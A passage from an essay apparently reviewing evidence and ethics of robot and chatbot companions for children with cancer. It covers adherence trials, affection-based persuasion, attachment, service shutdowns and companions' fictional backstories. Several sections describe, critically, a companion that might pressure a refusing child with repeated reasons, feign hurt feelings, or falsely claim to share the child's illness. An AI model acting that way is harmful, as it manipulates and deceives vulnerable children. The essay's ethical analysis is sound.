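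Among the 200 patients taking an antibiotic to prevent infection, bottle caps recorded 62.3% of prescribed doses in the Re-Mission group and 52.5% in the other group (p = 0.012). Blood tests on 54 patients taking mercaptopurine also favored the game, but the difference was clear for only one of the two breakdown products measured.

The antibiotic result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The standard deviation in the Re-Mission group was 62.9 percentage points, which is possible only if some patients opened the bottle more times than they had doses. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the finding depends on the statistical model, which adjusted for how many doses each patient had to take.

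Kato and colleagues also asked the patients to rate their own adherence. Both groups rated it equally high, and the ratings had almost no relation to the bottle cap data or the blood tests. If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they would have concluded that adherence was excellent and that the game was useless. Studies of robots and chatbots that rely on reports from children or parents could similarly miss a real effect or find a false one.

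### Lessons from robots

*Interactive Education on Sleep Hygiene with a Social Robot* (van Bindsbergen, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study in childhood cancer to an adherence study with a robot. It used a NAO robot called Hero the Sleep Professor to teach 28 children aged 8 to 12 about sleep at the Princess Máxima Center in Utrecht. The researchers excluded teenagers partly because they might find the robot patronizing. In a scripted session of about ten minutes, Hero asked 14 questions and gave advice on screens, bedtime routines, worries, exercise and food. The software ran the conversation, but a researcher often had to help the child answer.

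Two weeks later, the parents' average rating of their child's sleep habits had risen from 5.11 to 5.26 on a six-point scale (d = 0.39, p = 0.047). The improvement was small, and the ratings were already high. The study also had no control group. The parents had attended the lesson, taken home a magnet printed with the tips, and answered the same questionnaire twice, and any of these might have raised the scores without the robot.

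Robots have a longer record with type 1 diabetes, which requires children to check their blood sugar and take insulin every day. *Impact of digital health interventions for adolescents with type 1 diabetes mellitus* summarizes a Dutch trial from 2017 with 27 children. Those who played a quiz with a robot over three sessions learned more about diabetes than those who had usual care. Children had more fun with a robot that had a more personal manner than with a neutral one, but learned no more from it. According to *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a hidden operator helped tailor the robot's behavior to each child.

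A larger European project called PAL gave children a robot to meet in hospital and an animated version of it to use at home. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* reports a randomized trial with 49 children aged 7 to 14. After three months, the children with PAL had improved more in knowledge, self-care scores and quality of life than those with usual care. But PAL had no effect on blood sugar control, as measured by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and by the share of readings in the healthy range.

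Children also lost interest in PAL. In an earlier round with 35 children, most stopped using the app within weeks, once the novelty had worn off and they had run out of new things to do. At a diabetes camp, children who felt a stronger friendship with the robot were more motivated to do the tasks it set. The friendship may have motivated them, or children who liked the tasks may have come to like the robot.

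Work on asthma is at an earlier stage. Sangngam, Rungamornrat and colleagues (2025), in *A Companion Robot for Children With Asthma*, had 30 children aged 3 to 6 try a robot that teaches inhaler technique, but there was no comparison group. Another team proposed a robotic pet that would need feeding when the child's medicine was due, but *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports that the project was never evaluated.

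### No robot or chatbot trial in children's cancer

Nobody appears to have published a trial that measured whether a robot or chatbot gets children with cancer to take their medicine. Albargi and colleagues searched for digital adherence tools in children's cancer up to the end of 2025 and found nine reports. The reports covered a smart pillbox, text messages, reminder apps and games, but no robots or chatbots.

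There is also little research on children's chatbots in general. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found only nine studies with health-related outcomes, and none concerned cancer treatment. One tested a chatbot with 40 teenagers with diabetes in New Zealand. They felt less distress about their illness after six weeks, but their HbA1c didn't change. *Improving the Well-being of Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* describes this chatbot as 14 written lessons with a decision tree, so it was scripted.

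The average result in adults looks better, but it means little because results varied so much between trials. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence*, pooled six randomized trials and found a medium-sized benefit (0.69 standard deviations, from 0.17 to 1.22). In by far the largest trial, with 4,640 heart patients, adherence was 63.0% with a chatbot that sent reminders and 60.6% with usual care.

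The most promising results in young children came from tools aimed at their parents, which did not have to persuade the child. Albargi and colleagues describe a Chinese trial of a medication program in the messaging app WeChat for the families of 141 children with leukemia, whose average age was about five. After three months, 10% of the children in the app group had missed or incorrect doses, compared with 27% in the comparison group. *Are digital health interventions acceptable and effective at improving medication adherence* summarizes another Chinese trial, in which toddlers with asthma had sensors on their inhalers. The toddlers received 80.0% of their doses when their families got reminders and weekly feedback, compared with 45.9% when the sensor only counted doses.

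### When encouragement becomes pressure

Even if a companion improved adherence, it might do so by means we should object to. Davit Martirosyan of Expper Technologies told Wessling about a boy who had refused to eat for two days. Robin played with him for 15 or 20 minutes and then said it had to go. When the boy asked it to stay, Robin replied that it needed to charge its battery, and "you also need to charge yourself. You need to eat."

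Martirosyan's account ends there, so we don't know whether the boy ate. We also don't know who chose the line, though it was probably an operator, since the story dates from early in Robin's hospital work. In the same interview, Martirosyan said that Robin doesn't guide or push children to do things, but telling a boy that he needs to eat is at least guiding him.

This is gentle guidance, however. Robin does run on a battery, and food does give a child energy, so the comparison gives the boy a true reason to eat in terms he can understand. Robin didn't say it would be sad if he refused, or that it would return only if he ate. Either would have put pressure on him. A visit may be the best part of the day for a boy in isolation, and a promise to come back if he finishes his lunch would make Robin's company depend on his obedience.

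The boy may also have had a good reason not to eat. Chemotherapy can cause nausea and a sore mouth. If swallowing hurts and he eats to please Robin, the adults may miss a symptom they could have treated.

### Using a child's affection

Many people will feel that there is something wrong with using a child's love for a robot to get medicine into her. The argument for that view goes roughly like this:

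1. A child who loves a companion wants to please it and to keep it near.
2. When the companion asks her to accept a treatment, she therefore has a motive to agree that has nothing to do with whether the treatment is good for her.
3. Deliberately using such a motive to get her to accept what she would otherwise refuse is manipulation.
4. Manipulating a sick child is wrong.
5. So a companion should not use a child's affection to make her comply.

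The claim about what a child wants is plausible, and the PAL camp gives it some weak support. The definition of manipulation is more doubtful because it is too broad. It would include sticker charts, since a sticker has nothing to do with the merits of mercaptopurine, yet few people would call them manipulative. The child can see what the deal is, and the chart works just as well when she does, whereas "I'll be so sad if you don't take it" works only if she believes the robot will be sad. A narrower definition would count influence as manipulative when it depends on a false belief or on a fear of losing someone's affection.

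Parents and nurses often appeal to a child's affection to get the child to cooperate. A father asks for one more spoonful for Daddy, and a nurse says how proud she'll be. One could therefore argue that a robot the parents have agreed to should be allowed to do the same.

Part of the answer is that the father's feelings are real. If he tells his daughter he is worried, that is true, and he will still be there next year. He is also responsible for her, and he can see from her face when it is the wrong day to insist. If he asks a robot to remind her about her tablets, the reminder can carry some of his authority, but the robot doesn't feel his worry. A child life specialist who speaks through a teleoperated robot can judge when to stop, though the robot's sadness would still be made up. A company can put the same line into every robot it sells, though its writers have never met the children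 who will hear it.

The reply does succeed as an argument against a complete ban. A four-year-old can't weigh the risk of relapse, and her parents have already decided that she will take the tablet. If a robot cheers when she swallows it, it makes an unpleasant minute easier without overriding any decision of hers.

### A treatment she is free to refuse

Suppose a ten-year-old girl has a stiff knee after months of treatment. Exercises alone would probably get her walking comfortably again. An injection into the joint might get her there a few weeks sooner, but it would hurt. Her doctor and parents tell her the choice is hers, and she says no to the injection. Every afternoon she plays with an AI companion instructed to encourage treatment.

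If the companion says it would be proud of her for being brave, it turns a choice about her knee into a test of their friendship. The argument against using affection is strongest here, because the adults asked for her own decision and the companion's appeal would spoil it. The reply about parents no longer helps, because it would be just as wrong for her father to say "do it for me" after telling her that she could choose. Assent, a child's own agreement, means very little if everyone she loves keeps asking until she gives it.

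The child might, however, have refused because she thinks the needle will go through the bone. It would be unkind to leave her believing that, and correcting the mistake doesn't amount to pressuring her. The companion could ask what worries her and fetch someone who can show her the needle. If she still says no, the companion should drop the subject.

That might be difficult for a generative companion. If instructed to encourage treatment, a language model could treat her refusal as a problem to solve and politely offer a new reason each time. Unlike a nurse, who gets tired or has other patients to see, software can continue all afternoon, and a ten-year-old may give in just to get back to the game.

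### Rules for a companion that encourages

Before a companion encourages a child to do anything, her parents and clinicians should decide whether she may refuse. If she has to take a tablet, the companion can make it easier with a song, a countdown, or a choice between juice and yogurt, provided the adults are ready to give her either one. If she may refuse a treatment, the companion should explain it in words a clinician has approved, and pass on her questions and her answer.

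The companion can give true reasons and can praise her afterwards, but it should be just as warm on the days she refuses. It should never claim to be hurt or disappointed, and never make its next visit depend on what she does. These limits should also apply to required medicine, because such claims would still be false even though her parents have the right to insist on a tablet.

If a child refuses treatment, the companion should ask why once and then tell a nurse or parent. A script can enforce this limit exactly, but an instruction to a language model may not be enough. Adults should therefore test the model in long conversations, playing stubborn, frightened and bargaining children, before any child uses it.

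For young children, routine reminders should go to the parent who keeps the tablets. Teenagers who miss doses will probably do better with a text message and a parent who checks than with a cartoon companion. Any trial of a companion for adherence should measure adherence with electronic bottle caps or blood tests. It should also record how often children refused and whether a person came when they did, because otherwise a companion that wore children down would look like a success.

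## Companionship and attachment over a long illness

A robot can distract a child during one needle procedure in a single visit, but a companion has to come back. It should use what she told it days earlier and make her feel less lonely. Companionship matters most in the hours when nothing is happening, and there are many of these in two years of treatment.

Good evidence is therefore harder to get. A trial of companionship would have to follow children for months and ask both them and their parents how lonely the children feel. It would need to compare the companion with something else that fills time, such as a tablet, a soft toy or an extra hour a week with a child life specialist, because almost any attention will cheer up a bored child. It should also record how much time the child spends with other people, and keep measuring after the companion is taken away. To test whether the companion's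 memory matters, researchers could wipe it between visits for half the children.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Only two of the 13 trials that Hsu and colleagues reviewed went beyond a single session, so the rest can't show a lasting benefit. Those two were the trial of the psychologist's therapy sessions, which included only 11 children, and the trial of walks after day surgery. An earlier review, *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, covered six trials on children's health or well-being, none of which included a follow-up assessment.

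### A teddy bear with a specialist behind it

Huggable is a robotic teddy bear from the MIT Media Lab. In *Challenges in Developing Socially Assistive Robots in Pediatric Inpatient Care Context*, two of its developers, Jeong and Breazeal, hoped that a future version would become "a friend and a confidant" over repeated hospital visits. The trial at Boston Children's Hospital gave each child one session. *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan, 2019) reports that the trial randomly assigned 54 patients aged 3 to 10 to the robot, an animated version of the bear on a tablet, or an ordinary plush bear. *Huggable* (Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017) reports that 33 of these children were on the hematology-oncology or bone marrow transplant wards.

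A child life specialist sat with every child. For the robot and the tablet, a second specialist worked out of sight, choosing the bear's movements and speaking for it. Software raised the pitch of her voice, partly so that children wouldn't recognize someone they knew. Huggable was therefore fully teleoperated. Harlow and Ross (2019), in *Social robots increase joy, decrease sadness in hospitalized pediatric patients*, give these results for the three groups:

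| Version of the bear | Children | Average session | Called it fun | Wanted to play again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 18 | 26.4 minutes | 93% | 92% |
| Tablet | 17 | 21.7 minutes | 94% | 92% |
| Plush | 19 | 7.8 minutes | 75% | 63% |

Children liked the tablet bear as much as the robot, which costs far more to build. The robot and the tablet bear each came with two trained specialists, while the plush bear came with one, who worked it like a puppet. Hsu and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because the plush bear group may have been more than a passive control. The trial compared different ways of delivering skilled human attention, so it doesn't show what a robot would do for a child without the specialists.

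The children with the robot reported a more positive mood than those with the plush bear (4.56 against 3.39 on a questionnaire). Only children aged six and over received that questionnaire. In a thesis on the same trial, *The Impact of Social Robots on Young Patients' Socio-emotional Well-being*, Jeong (2017) counted 29 of them, 8 of whom didn't complete it, leaving 21 across three groups. Jeong also found no significant change in the children's own ratings of mood, pain or anxiety. The two analyses may have compared different things, such as scores after the session in one and change during it in the other. Even so, the result is fragile because it depends on the analysis and on about seven children per group.

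Logan also reports more joyful and agreeable interactions with the robot. Software scored joy and agreeableness from transcripts of what people said. The joy score covered everyone in the room, including the specialists, and differed between the groups only when the child had started the session in less than the best possible mood. For agreeableness, Jeong left out 18 children from the hematology-oncology and intensive care units because patients there had said too little to score. That finding therefore comes from surgical and transplant patients and excludes many of the children with cancer, who may have needed company most.

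Many of the children were also exhausted. Jeong and colleagues left 17 children out of their analysis of physical movement because the children were too tired to move much. The specialists preferred the plush bear for the most fatigued children, since a child is expected to answer a bear that talks. Jeong and Breazeal report that most of the recent transplant patients enjoyed the robot but ended the session to take a nap. A very sick child may need a companion that can lie on the bed and do nothing.

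Jeong and Breazeal also explain why long trials are rare. Treatment schedules changed, children became too ill or too tired, and many sessions were cancelled, some with about an hour's notice. No one could predict when a discharged child would return. A companion that relies on regular visits would face the same problems, and a cancelled visit may upset a child who has waited all day for it.

### A warm robot in the playroom

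LOVOT, from the Japanese company Groove X, is soft, about as warm as a human body, and made to be held and stroked. It doesn't hold conversations, so it can't give a harmful answer to a child who asks about dying.

In 2026, Iwai, Matsumaru and colleagues published *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children*, the first study of the LOVOT robot in pediatric care. They kept two of the robots in the playroom of a children's ward in Amagasaki, Japan, for about 11 months and surveyed caregivers and staff. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much better, 110 caregivers rated their children's enjoyment of hospital life at 4.47 and their stress and anxiety at 4.17. The 32 staff members gave similar ratings and noticed no clear increase in their workload.

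These ratings are weak evidence of an effect. Iwai and colleagues asked people only once, after LOVOT had arrived, how things had changed. They had no earlier measurements or comparison ward, and children in hospital often cheer up because they are getting better. An estimated 625 children had used the playroom, and 115 caregivers replied, a response rate of about 18.4%. The forms were in the playroom, so families who enjoyed being there were more likely to fill one in. Among the staff, 14 of the 32 had contact with LOVOT about once a month or less, so some probably based their ratings on what they had heard about it.

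The study also has little bearing on long illness, since about 69% of the children had been in hospital for a week or less and only 12 had been there for a month or more. Ratings were also good for children who stayed longer than a week, which is mildly encouraging, but a child in isolation usually can't visit a shared playroom.

Observers may see a more mixed picture than questionnaires suggest. Tanaka, Makino and colleagues (2021), in *The pilot study of group robot intervention on pediatric inpatients*, recorded how 127 chronically ill children behaved in group sessions with aibo, Sony's robot dog. About two thirds of what the children expressed was positive, and about a quarter was negative or inappropriate. The negative responses don't necessarily mean the dog was a poor companion, because a child who can be grumpy with it may be more at ease than one who smiles because adults are watching.

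### The duck and the missing results

The study that comes closest to testing companionship in childhood cancer used a toy that a child can keep nearby every day. My Special Aflac Duck is a plush duck that nuzzles, quacks and moves when a child strokes it. It comes with seven tokens for feelings, such as angry, scared and silly. When the child touches a token to the duck, the duck acts out that feeling, and a parent or nurse can see which one the child chose. An attachment lets the child pretend to give the duck medicine through a port.

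Children's Healthcare of Atlanta's *Parents and Caregivers Report a Reduction in Anxiety and Distress* (2024) describes a trial of the duck with 160 patients aged 3 to 10 at eight American hospitals. Parents, child life specialists and older patients answered questionnaires at the first appointment and again after a week, a month and three months. Preliminary results favored the duck for distress, nausea, pain, and anxiety about treatment and procedures, but the announcement gives no numbers for these benefits. Aflac, the insurance company whose mascot is the duck, paid for the trial and helps fund the cancer center that led it.

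The researchers said in April 2024 that they were submitting the results to a journal, but no article appears to have followed. Veeva's *Distress in the Pediatric Oncology Setting* lists the trial (NCT04409301) as completed. Aflac still calls the findings preliminary on its website.

The full results matter because the trial assigned the duck by hospital rather than by child, so every patient at a given hospital was in the same group. Children at one hospital share nurses, routines and child life specialists, which makes their results more alike. The usual correction divides the number of children by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per hospital and ρ measures how similar their results are. The announcement doesn't give ρ, but with a modest value of 0.05 and 20 children per hospital, the divisor would be 1.95, and 160 children would provide about as much information as 82 randomized individually.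 With eight hospitals, one or two with unusually good child life programs could also account for much of a difference between the groups.

Still, the trial has a comparison group, which studies of companionship need. Its full title contrasts the duck with "natural adaptation", the way children get used to treatment on their own. Without a comparison group, any toy introduced in the frightening first week of treatment would seem to work by the third month.

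### Attachment and dependence

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean a bond with one particular figure. A frightened child goes to that figure, calms down nearby, and protests when the figure leaves. The idea comes from research on infants and their parents, but it can also apply to a robot bear, since toddlers treat a favorite blanket in some of the same ways. A child is attached to a companion if she wants that one and no other, looks for it when she is upset, and misses it when it is gone.

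A child is dependent on an AI companion if she can't sleep, accept a needle or tell anyone she is in pain unless the companion is there, even though she could do so before or could have learned to.

Attachment to an AI companion is different from dependence on it. A girl who cries for an evening because the robot has gone for repair, then climbs into her father's lap and asks for a story, is attached to the robot but doesn't depend on it. A boy who isn't attached to any particular voice or tablet, but can't fall asleep without a voice from one, is dependent, and he has the bigger problem even though the girl is sadder.

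Attachment can be useful. Asiain (2026) reported in *Peluches de niños enfermos cobran vida con IA en el Niño Jesús* that children with cancer at the Niño Jesús hospital in Madrid hear AI-made stories in which their own soft toys go through the illness and its tests with them. The hospital is building on a bond that the child already had, and the child will still have the toy if the story service closes.

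Depending heavily on a robot during the worst month of chemotherapy could be as sensible for a child as using crutches for a broken leg, which everyone expects to be temporary. Dependence becomes harmful if it continues when she no longer needs the robot, if she stops turning to people, or if she loses the robot before she is ready.

Staff can often tell whether a child has become dependent on the companion by taking it away for a day, with warning and at a quiet time, and watching what the child does. Hsu and colleagues name emotional overdependence as an ethical concern, but only four of their 13 trials discussed ethics, and those focused on physical and psychological safety. We therefore have almost no idea how often dependence happens.

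Manufacturers have a commercial reason to encourage attachment, and some choose their words accordingly. People at Sony avoid words like "product" and "reboot" when they talk about Aibo, according to ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026). That may be harmless among adult fans, but "reboot" is the kinder word for a six-year-old whose robot dog has just frozen, because it means that someone can switch the dog back on.

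### Does a companion crowd people out?

If a robot keeps a sick child happy for an afternoon, his tired mother can go home and shower, which is good for both of them. But if it does so every afternoon, she may start coming less often, and the nurse who used to sit with him for a minute may stop doing so. A manager who sees that the children are content may decide that the ward needs fewer child life specialists. Each decision is understandable, but together they could leave a child spending most of the day with a machine.

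The child could also bring this about himself, because the robot may be easier company. His father looks frightened and his friends don't know what to say, while the robot always sounds cheerful.

Defenders of companions make two replies that are easily confused. MIT Media Lab describes the robot Huggable as a member of a three-way interaction, which should enhance a child's social network and not replace anyone in it. Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* instead suggests that such robots could help meet children's emotional needs when caregivers and staff can't be present. A robot might be good at bringing people together but bad at supporting a child in their absence, or the reverse.

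There is some evidence that a robot companion may draw relatives into conversation. In the Huggable trial, relatives spoke most when the child had the robot and least when the child had the plush bear, although nobody had asked them to join in. Session length explains part of this difference, since Jeong and colleagues counted remarks per session and the robot sessions lasted more than three times as long as the bear sessions. It explains less of the difference between the robot and the tablet, whose sessions were closer in length. But children with the plush bear spent the largest share of the session looking at people other than the specialist, followed by those with the robot and then those with the tablet.

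In Okita's 2013 study of 18 girls and Paro, the robotic seal, pain fell significantly when the girl's mother was present but not when the girl was alone with the seal, according to Medical Xpress' *Can therapy using robots reduce pain and anxiety among pediatric patients?* (2013). The parent's pain rating fell along with the child's. Okita attributed this to "parental modeling", in which children learn to cope by watching an adult cope.

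This would fit a robot that gives a mother and daughter something to do together. But Okita had no group in which the mother came without the seal. The seal may have helped the mother help her daughter, or half an hour of playing cards with her mother might have helped the girl as much. The study can't separate these possibilities, so it doesn't show that the robot got anyone more involved.

The Paro study bears more directly on hospitals' reply that a companion can help while nobody else is available, and its result is discouraging. The girls alone with Paro were in roughly that situation, and their pain didn't change. Nine girls and half an hour are very little evidence, and a result about pain may not apply to loneliness. Still, none of the other studies here tested a child alone with a companion. Huggable was used with a specialist at the bedside, and LOVOT was kept in a shared room.

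Whether a companion displaces people probably depends on when it is used. Suppose a girl's father works nights and can visit only from five to seven. A robot that arrives at half past five may well draw her attention away from him, whereas at two in the afternoon it would be an alternative to television. A companion should normally be away during family visits unless the family asks for it. When relatives are in the room, it should offer games that need them, such as having the girl teach her father a riddle she learned at lunch.

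Hospitals should also count the hours that parents, volunteers and child life specialists spend with patients, both before a companion arrives and six months later. None of the studies described here reported such a count. If the hours fall, the companion is replacing people, even if its makers didn't intend it to. A hospital that can't afford both a robot and a specialist should hire the specialist, since Huggable needed a specialist to speak for it and a specialist can comfort a child without a robot.

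### When the companion goes away

A child's time with a companion eventually ends, most happily when she is discharged. She can be delighted to go home and still grieve for the robot that stays on the ward. Children soon expect to see the robot again. After only one session, children in the Boston trial were inviting Huggable to come back and meet their families, according to Robohub's *Study: Social robots can benefit hospitalized children* (2019). The researchers imagined a future version that would go home with the child and send clinicians updates on how she was doing. That would only postpone the separation, and it would put a monitoring device in her bedroom.

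Companion robots also break down. In the trial by Ali and colleagues, the NAO robot had technical problems with 26 of 43 children, including freezes, shutdowns and falls. If the robot is only a distraction, a nurse can use a phone instead, but a child with leukemia who sees it as a friend may think it has died. An adult should promptly explain that the machine has stopped working, that it isn't in pain, and that someone will try to repair it. If the hospital brings a replacement, staff should tell the child. Otherwise, when the new robot doesn't know her dog's name, she may conclude that her friend has stopped caring about her.

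A company can withdraw all its companions at once. Moxie was a small robot, costing about $800, for children of about five to ten. It held conversations using a language model on remote servers. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told families that a funding round had collapsed, that the company was closing, and that the robots could stop working within days. Embodied gave parents a considerate letter to help them explain this to their children, but it was a poor substitute for a plan made in advance. Later, software called OpenMoxie let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home, which showed that it could have worked without Embodied's servers all along if someone had prepared for it.

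Character.AI, whose users talk with chatbots that play characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running, but that the accounts of users under 18 would not be transferred. A service can therefore continue while every child on it loses the companion she knew. A hospital might easily overlook this risk if its contract guaranteed only that the product would remain available.

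Even a stable program can end before a child's treatment does. Honda's ten Haru robots in Seville are due to stay in service until 2027, but a child who starts leukemia treatment there in December 2026 will need about two years of it. The hospital may well extend the program. If it doesn't, she could lose the robot in the middle of chemotherapy.

### When another child dies

Some patients on a children's cancer ward get to know each other through the robot. Suppose a boy called Mateo teaches it a joke, and later he dies. The next day, a girl in the playroom asks the robot for a joke, and it says, "Here's one Mateo taught me!"

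A feature that seemed charming on Friday has become cruel, though the robot has not malfunctioned. A scripted robot with no memory wouldn't mention Mateo. A human operator would avoid mentioning him if she knew what had happened, but an operator in another city might not know. A generative companion with a long memory is the most likely to bring him up, and it could do so in a sentence that no one foresaw.

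Someone on the ward has to be responsible for telling the companion's operators about a child's death before another patient uses it. The operators should stop it from bringing up the child, and have it call a member of staff if other children ask where he is. A nurse or child life specialist who knows those children should break the news, because some of them may be close to death themselves and their parents may want to be there.

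But staff shouldn't simply delete Mateo from the robot's memory. His friends may want to hear the penguin joke again, and a companion that acts as though he never existed would teach them that people on the ward forget children who die. His parents should decide whether the joke stays. They may also want to keep a drawing or photograph of him with the robot, and the hospital should ask them gently, when they're able to think about it.

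If a dying child is attached to a companion, keeping it available matters more than at any earlier point in the illness. A hospital that lends robots only to inpatients might ask for one back when a girl goes home for her last weeks. It should let her keep the robot or arrange video visits with it, unless she or her parents no longer want it. Worries about dependence matter little here, since they are mostly about how she will manage later.

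### Planning the goodbye

No one seems to have tested how best to take a companion away from a seriously ill child, so the following advice is based on the cases above and on ordinary experience of how children handle partings.

Staff should prepare the child for the goodbye from the first meeting. A child life specialist can explain that the robot belongs to the hospital, visits many children and stays behind when patients go home. The child may still become attached, but won't expect to take the robot home. As discharge approaches, the specialist should mark the date of the last visit on a calendar with the child and space the visits further apart. At the last visit, the child should have something to do, such as teaching the robot a song for the next patient, and a keepsake that doesn't need a battery or an account. The robot can say that it enjoyed the games only if the team has decided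 that saying so is honest. It should never beg the child to stay or say that it will be lonely.

The specialist should also help the child decide who will take over what the companion did for her. For example, her brother could learn the game she played with it before every blood draw. If she talked to it at night, an adult needs to know that before she goes home, because she may still want someone to talk to at night.

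Some children leave in a hurry, by ambulance or because a bed has opened up elsewhere. Staff can record a short farewell for them in advance or arrange a video call the following week. A child may also return after a year with a relapse, and she will probably ask for the robot before the doctor. By then, the hospital should know whether it still has the robot and whether it may still use the information the robot stored about her.

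Continuity of service depends mostly on the contract. Before a hospital offers a companion for the length of an illness, the supplier should agree to support it until every child who has started using it finishes treatment, or to give at least several months' notice before ending support. The companion needs a basic mode that works without the supplier's servers, even if it can then only play songs and tell stored stories. The ward should have a spare unit and a copy of each child's harmless details, such as a nickname and favorite game, that staff can read to the child or load into a replacement. Software updates need care because a new language model can change a companion's manner overnight, and the familiar companion may then seem like a stranger to the child.

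Small suppliers may be unable to promise all this, and some hospitals won't be able to pay for it. Hospitals can still use a robot for single visits if they describe it to children as a visitor. A soft toy and a person who comes every Tuesday may be the better choice when a child needs company for two years.

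## Pretence and honesty about being a machine

Most companions have a backstory. Robin is said to come from outer space, and a chatbot for young cancer patients in Japan was presented as a psychology student called Aoi. A child may enjoy such a story as a game, or believe it and act on it.

### Deception and make-believe

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be deliberate. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) reject Carson's rough definition, "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". They side with Bok, who holds that deception, unlike lying, can be unintentional. One of their examples is the baby doll that care homes give to people with dementia. Some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, although its maker only meant to sell a toy. Sorell and Draper, whom they criticize,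 count a robot as deceptive only if its designers want people to take it for a real human or animal, and hardly anyone takes Robin for a real girl.

The Sharkeys' definition is more useful in a hospital, because a girl who thinks the robot will be lonely without her will worry about it whatever its designers intended. Their intentions matter more when we decide whom to blame.

Make-believe also involves saying false things. If a girl hands her father an empty cup and he says "Delicious tea", he hasn't deceived her, because they both know the cup is empty. Either of them can stop the game, and if she asks whether the cup really has tea in it, he will tell her. Similarly, a companion's fiction is make-believe when the child knows it is a game and gets a straight answer if she sincerely asks for one.

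A companion can also be too literal. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. The reply was true, but honesty doesn't require a companion to refuse a child's game.

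### What children believe about robots

Whether a fiction is a game depends on what the child already believes, and young children are unsure about robots. *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* asked three- and five-year-olds whether animals, man-made objects and two robots, Dash and the more human-looking NAO, were alive and could think, feel and talk. Many of the hospital trials used NAO. The three-year-olds mostly knew that animals are alive (73%) but otherwise did no better than chance, even about objects. The five-year-olds mostly knew that animals are alive (93%) and that objects aren't (84%), but were split on whether either robot was alive. They tended to deny that Dash could think, feel or talk, and were split about NAO.

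An even split could mean that every child was guessing or that half firmly believed NAO had a mind. Either way, staff can't assume that a five-year-old knows what she is talking to.

Children also judge by different cues at different ages. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed 120 children aged three to five videos of humanoid robots with an experimenter. Whether the robot could move around affected the four-year-olds' judgements. A four-year-old who has watched Robin roll down the corridor may give that more weight than what her mother tells her about computers.

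By about age seven to ten, children often recognize that a robot is a machine but keep up a kind of belief or pretend play with it. *The robot that stayed* gives the example of a nine-year-old who knows that it is "just a robot" and still senses a personality in it. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, found the same mixture in eight of the 35 studies they reviewed. A child could explain that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask for its favorite color, which looks much more like make-believe than confusion.

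Making the companion look like a machine may help only a little. Earlier research cited in *A child-robot theater afterschool program* found that children and adults attribute more feelings to humanoid robots than to ones with mechanical faces. But in ten of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children treated plainly non-human characters, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon, as social beings because the characters replied sensibly.

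Standard disclaimers probably do little for the youngest children, since a three-year-old is unlikely to learn much from the words "language model". According to Jayathilake and Ma, only school-age children and teenagers recognized phrases such as "As an AI language model". That finding comes from two studies, and the youngest child in one of them was nine, so it partly reflects whom researchers have tested.

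In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children made up stories with an AI, with a parent, and with both together. Those who most strongly believed the AI could see or hear had more activity in a brain region associated with thinking about other minds when alone with the AI, and less when a parent joined in. The researchers suggest that a parent can interpret the AI's odd replies and explain its limits, but a correlation with brain activity is only indirect evidence for this.

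Researchers count "it can hear me" as a sign that a child is treating a machine as a person. But a child who says this about a hospital robot is often right. Haru has microphones and cameras, and a person may be listening through Robin. On a ward, wrongly assuming that nobody can hear is more dangerous than overestimating what the robot hears.

### Robin's life story

Robin speaks in the voice of a seven-year-old girl and has a biography written by its maker, Expper. Martirosyan, the company's co-founder, told Wessling that in this biography Robin came to Earth from the universe, dreams of going back but can't, and wants to become friends with everyone. In the same interview, he said that machines "definitely cannot be" people's friends.

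The space story is mostly harmless, because a child's care doesn't depend on where Robin was born. When staff visit a boy who has spent six weeks in isolation, they might still leave out the part about Robin being unable to go home. It could comfort him that Robin is stuck too, or it could make him cry.

Robin also tells children that it has had the procedure they are about to have. This is untrue, as Robin has no arms or veins. Luca, the boy with leukemia, watched Robin's cartoon of itself getting an intravenous line. Child life specialist Micaela Cotas, who was there, told Golden that the cartoon presents Robin as having had the same procedures, "just like a peer".

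The cartoon may well be good preparation, much as a doll with a central line is. But if Robin adds that it has had the procedure too, Luca could reasonably take the cartoon as a true account and conclude that someone like him had a needle and was fine, though Robin never had one. The same film could be introduced as a story about a character called Robin and keep everything that prepares him for the needle. A trial could compare the two versions, but none of the trials described in earlier sections did so.

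Some chatbots go further and claim to have had the illness. Jayathilake and Ma mention one whose personas were peers with cancer, and *Collective Voice* (2025) explores a chatbot that plays someone who has recovered from an eating disorder. The motive is understandable, since former patients have a credibility that professionals lack and there are too few of them. But their credibility comes from having recovered. When a chatbot tells a teenager with leukemia "I had this too, and I'm fine now", it offers her evidence about survival even though it could never have died. If a hospital wants her to hear from a survivor, the companion can share a real survivor's words, with permission, and say whose they are.

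### Kokoro and Aoi

Hasei, Hanzawa and colleagues (2025) at Okayama University Hospital in Japan built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and published the chatbots' instructions in *Empowering pediatric, adolescent, and young adult patients with cancer*. The chatbot for elementary and middle school children was "Kokoro", an excellent student who had completed studies in clinical psychology. The instructions described the young patients as Kokoro's friends and told the chatbot to talk as if to a close friend. Its picture showed an anime girl of about the patients' own age, which is unusually young to have completed those studies.

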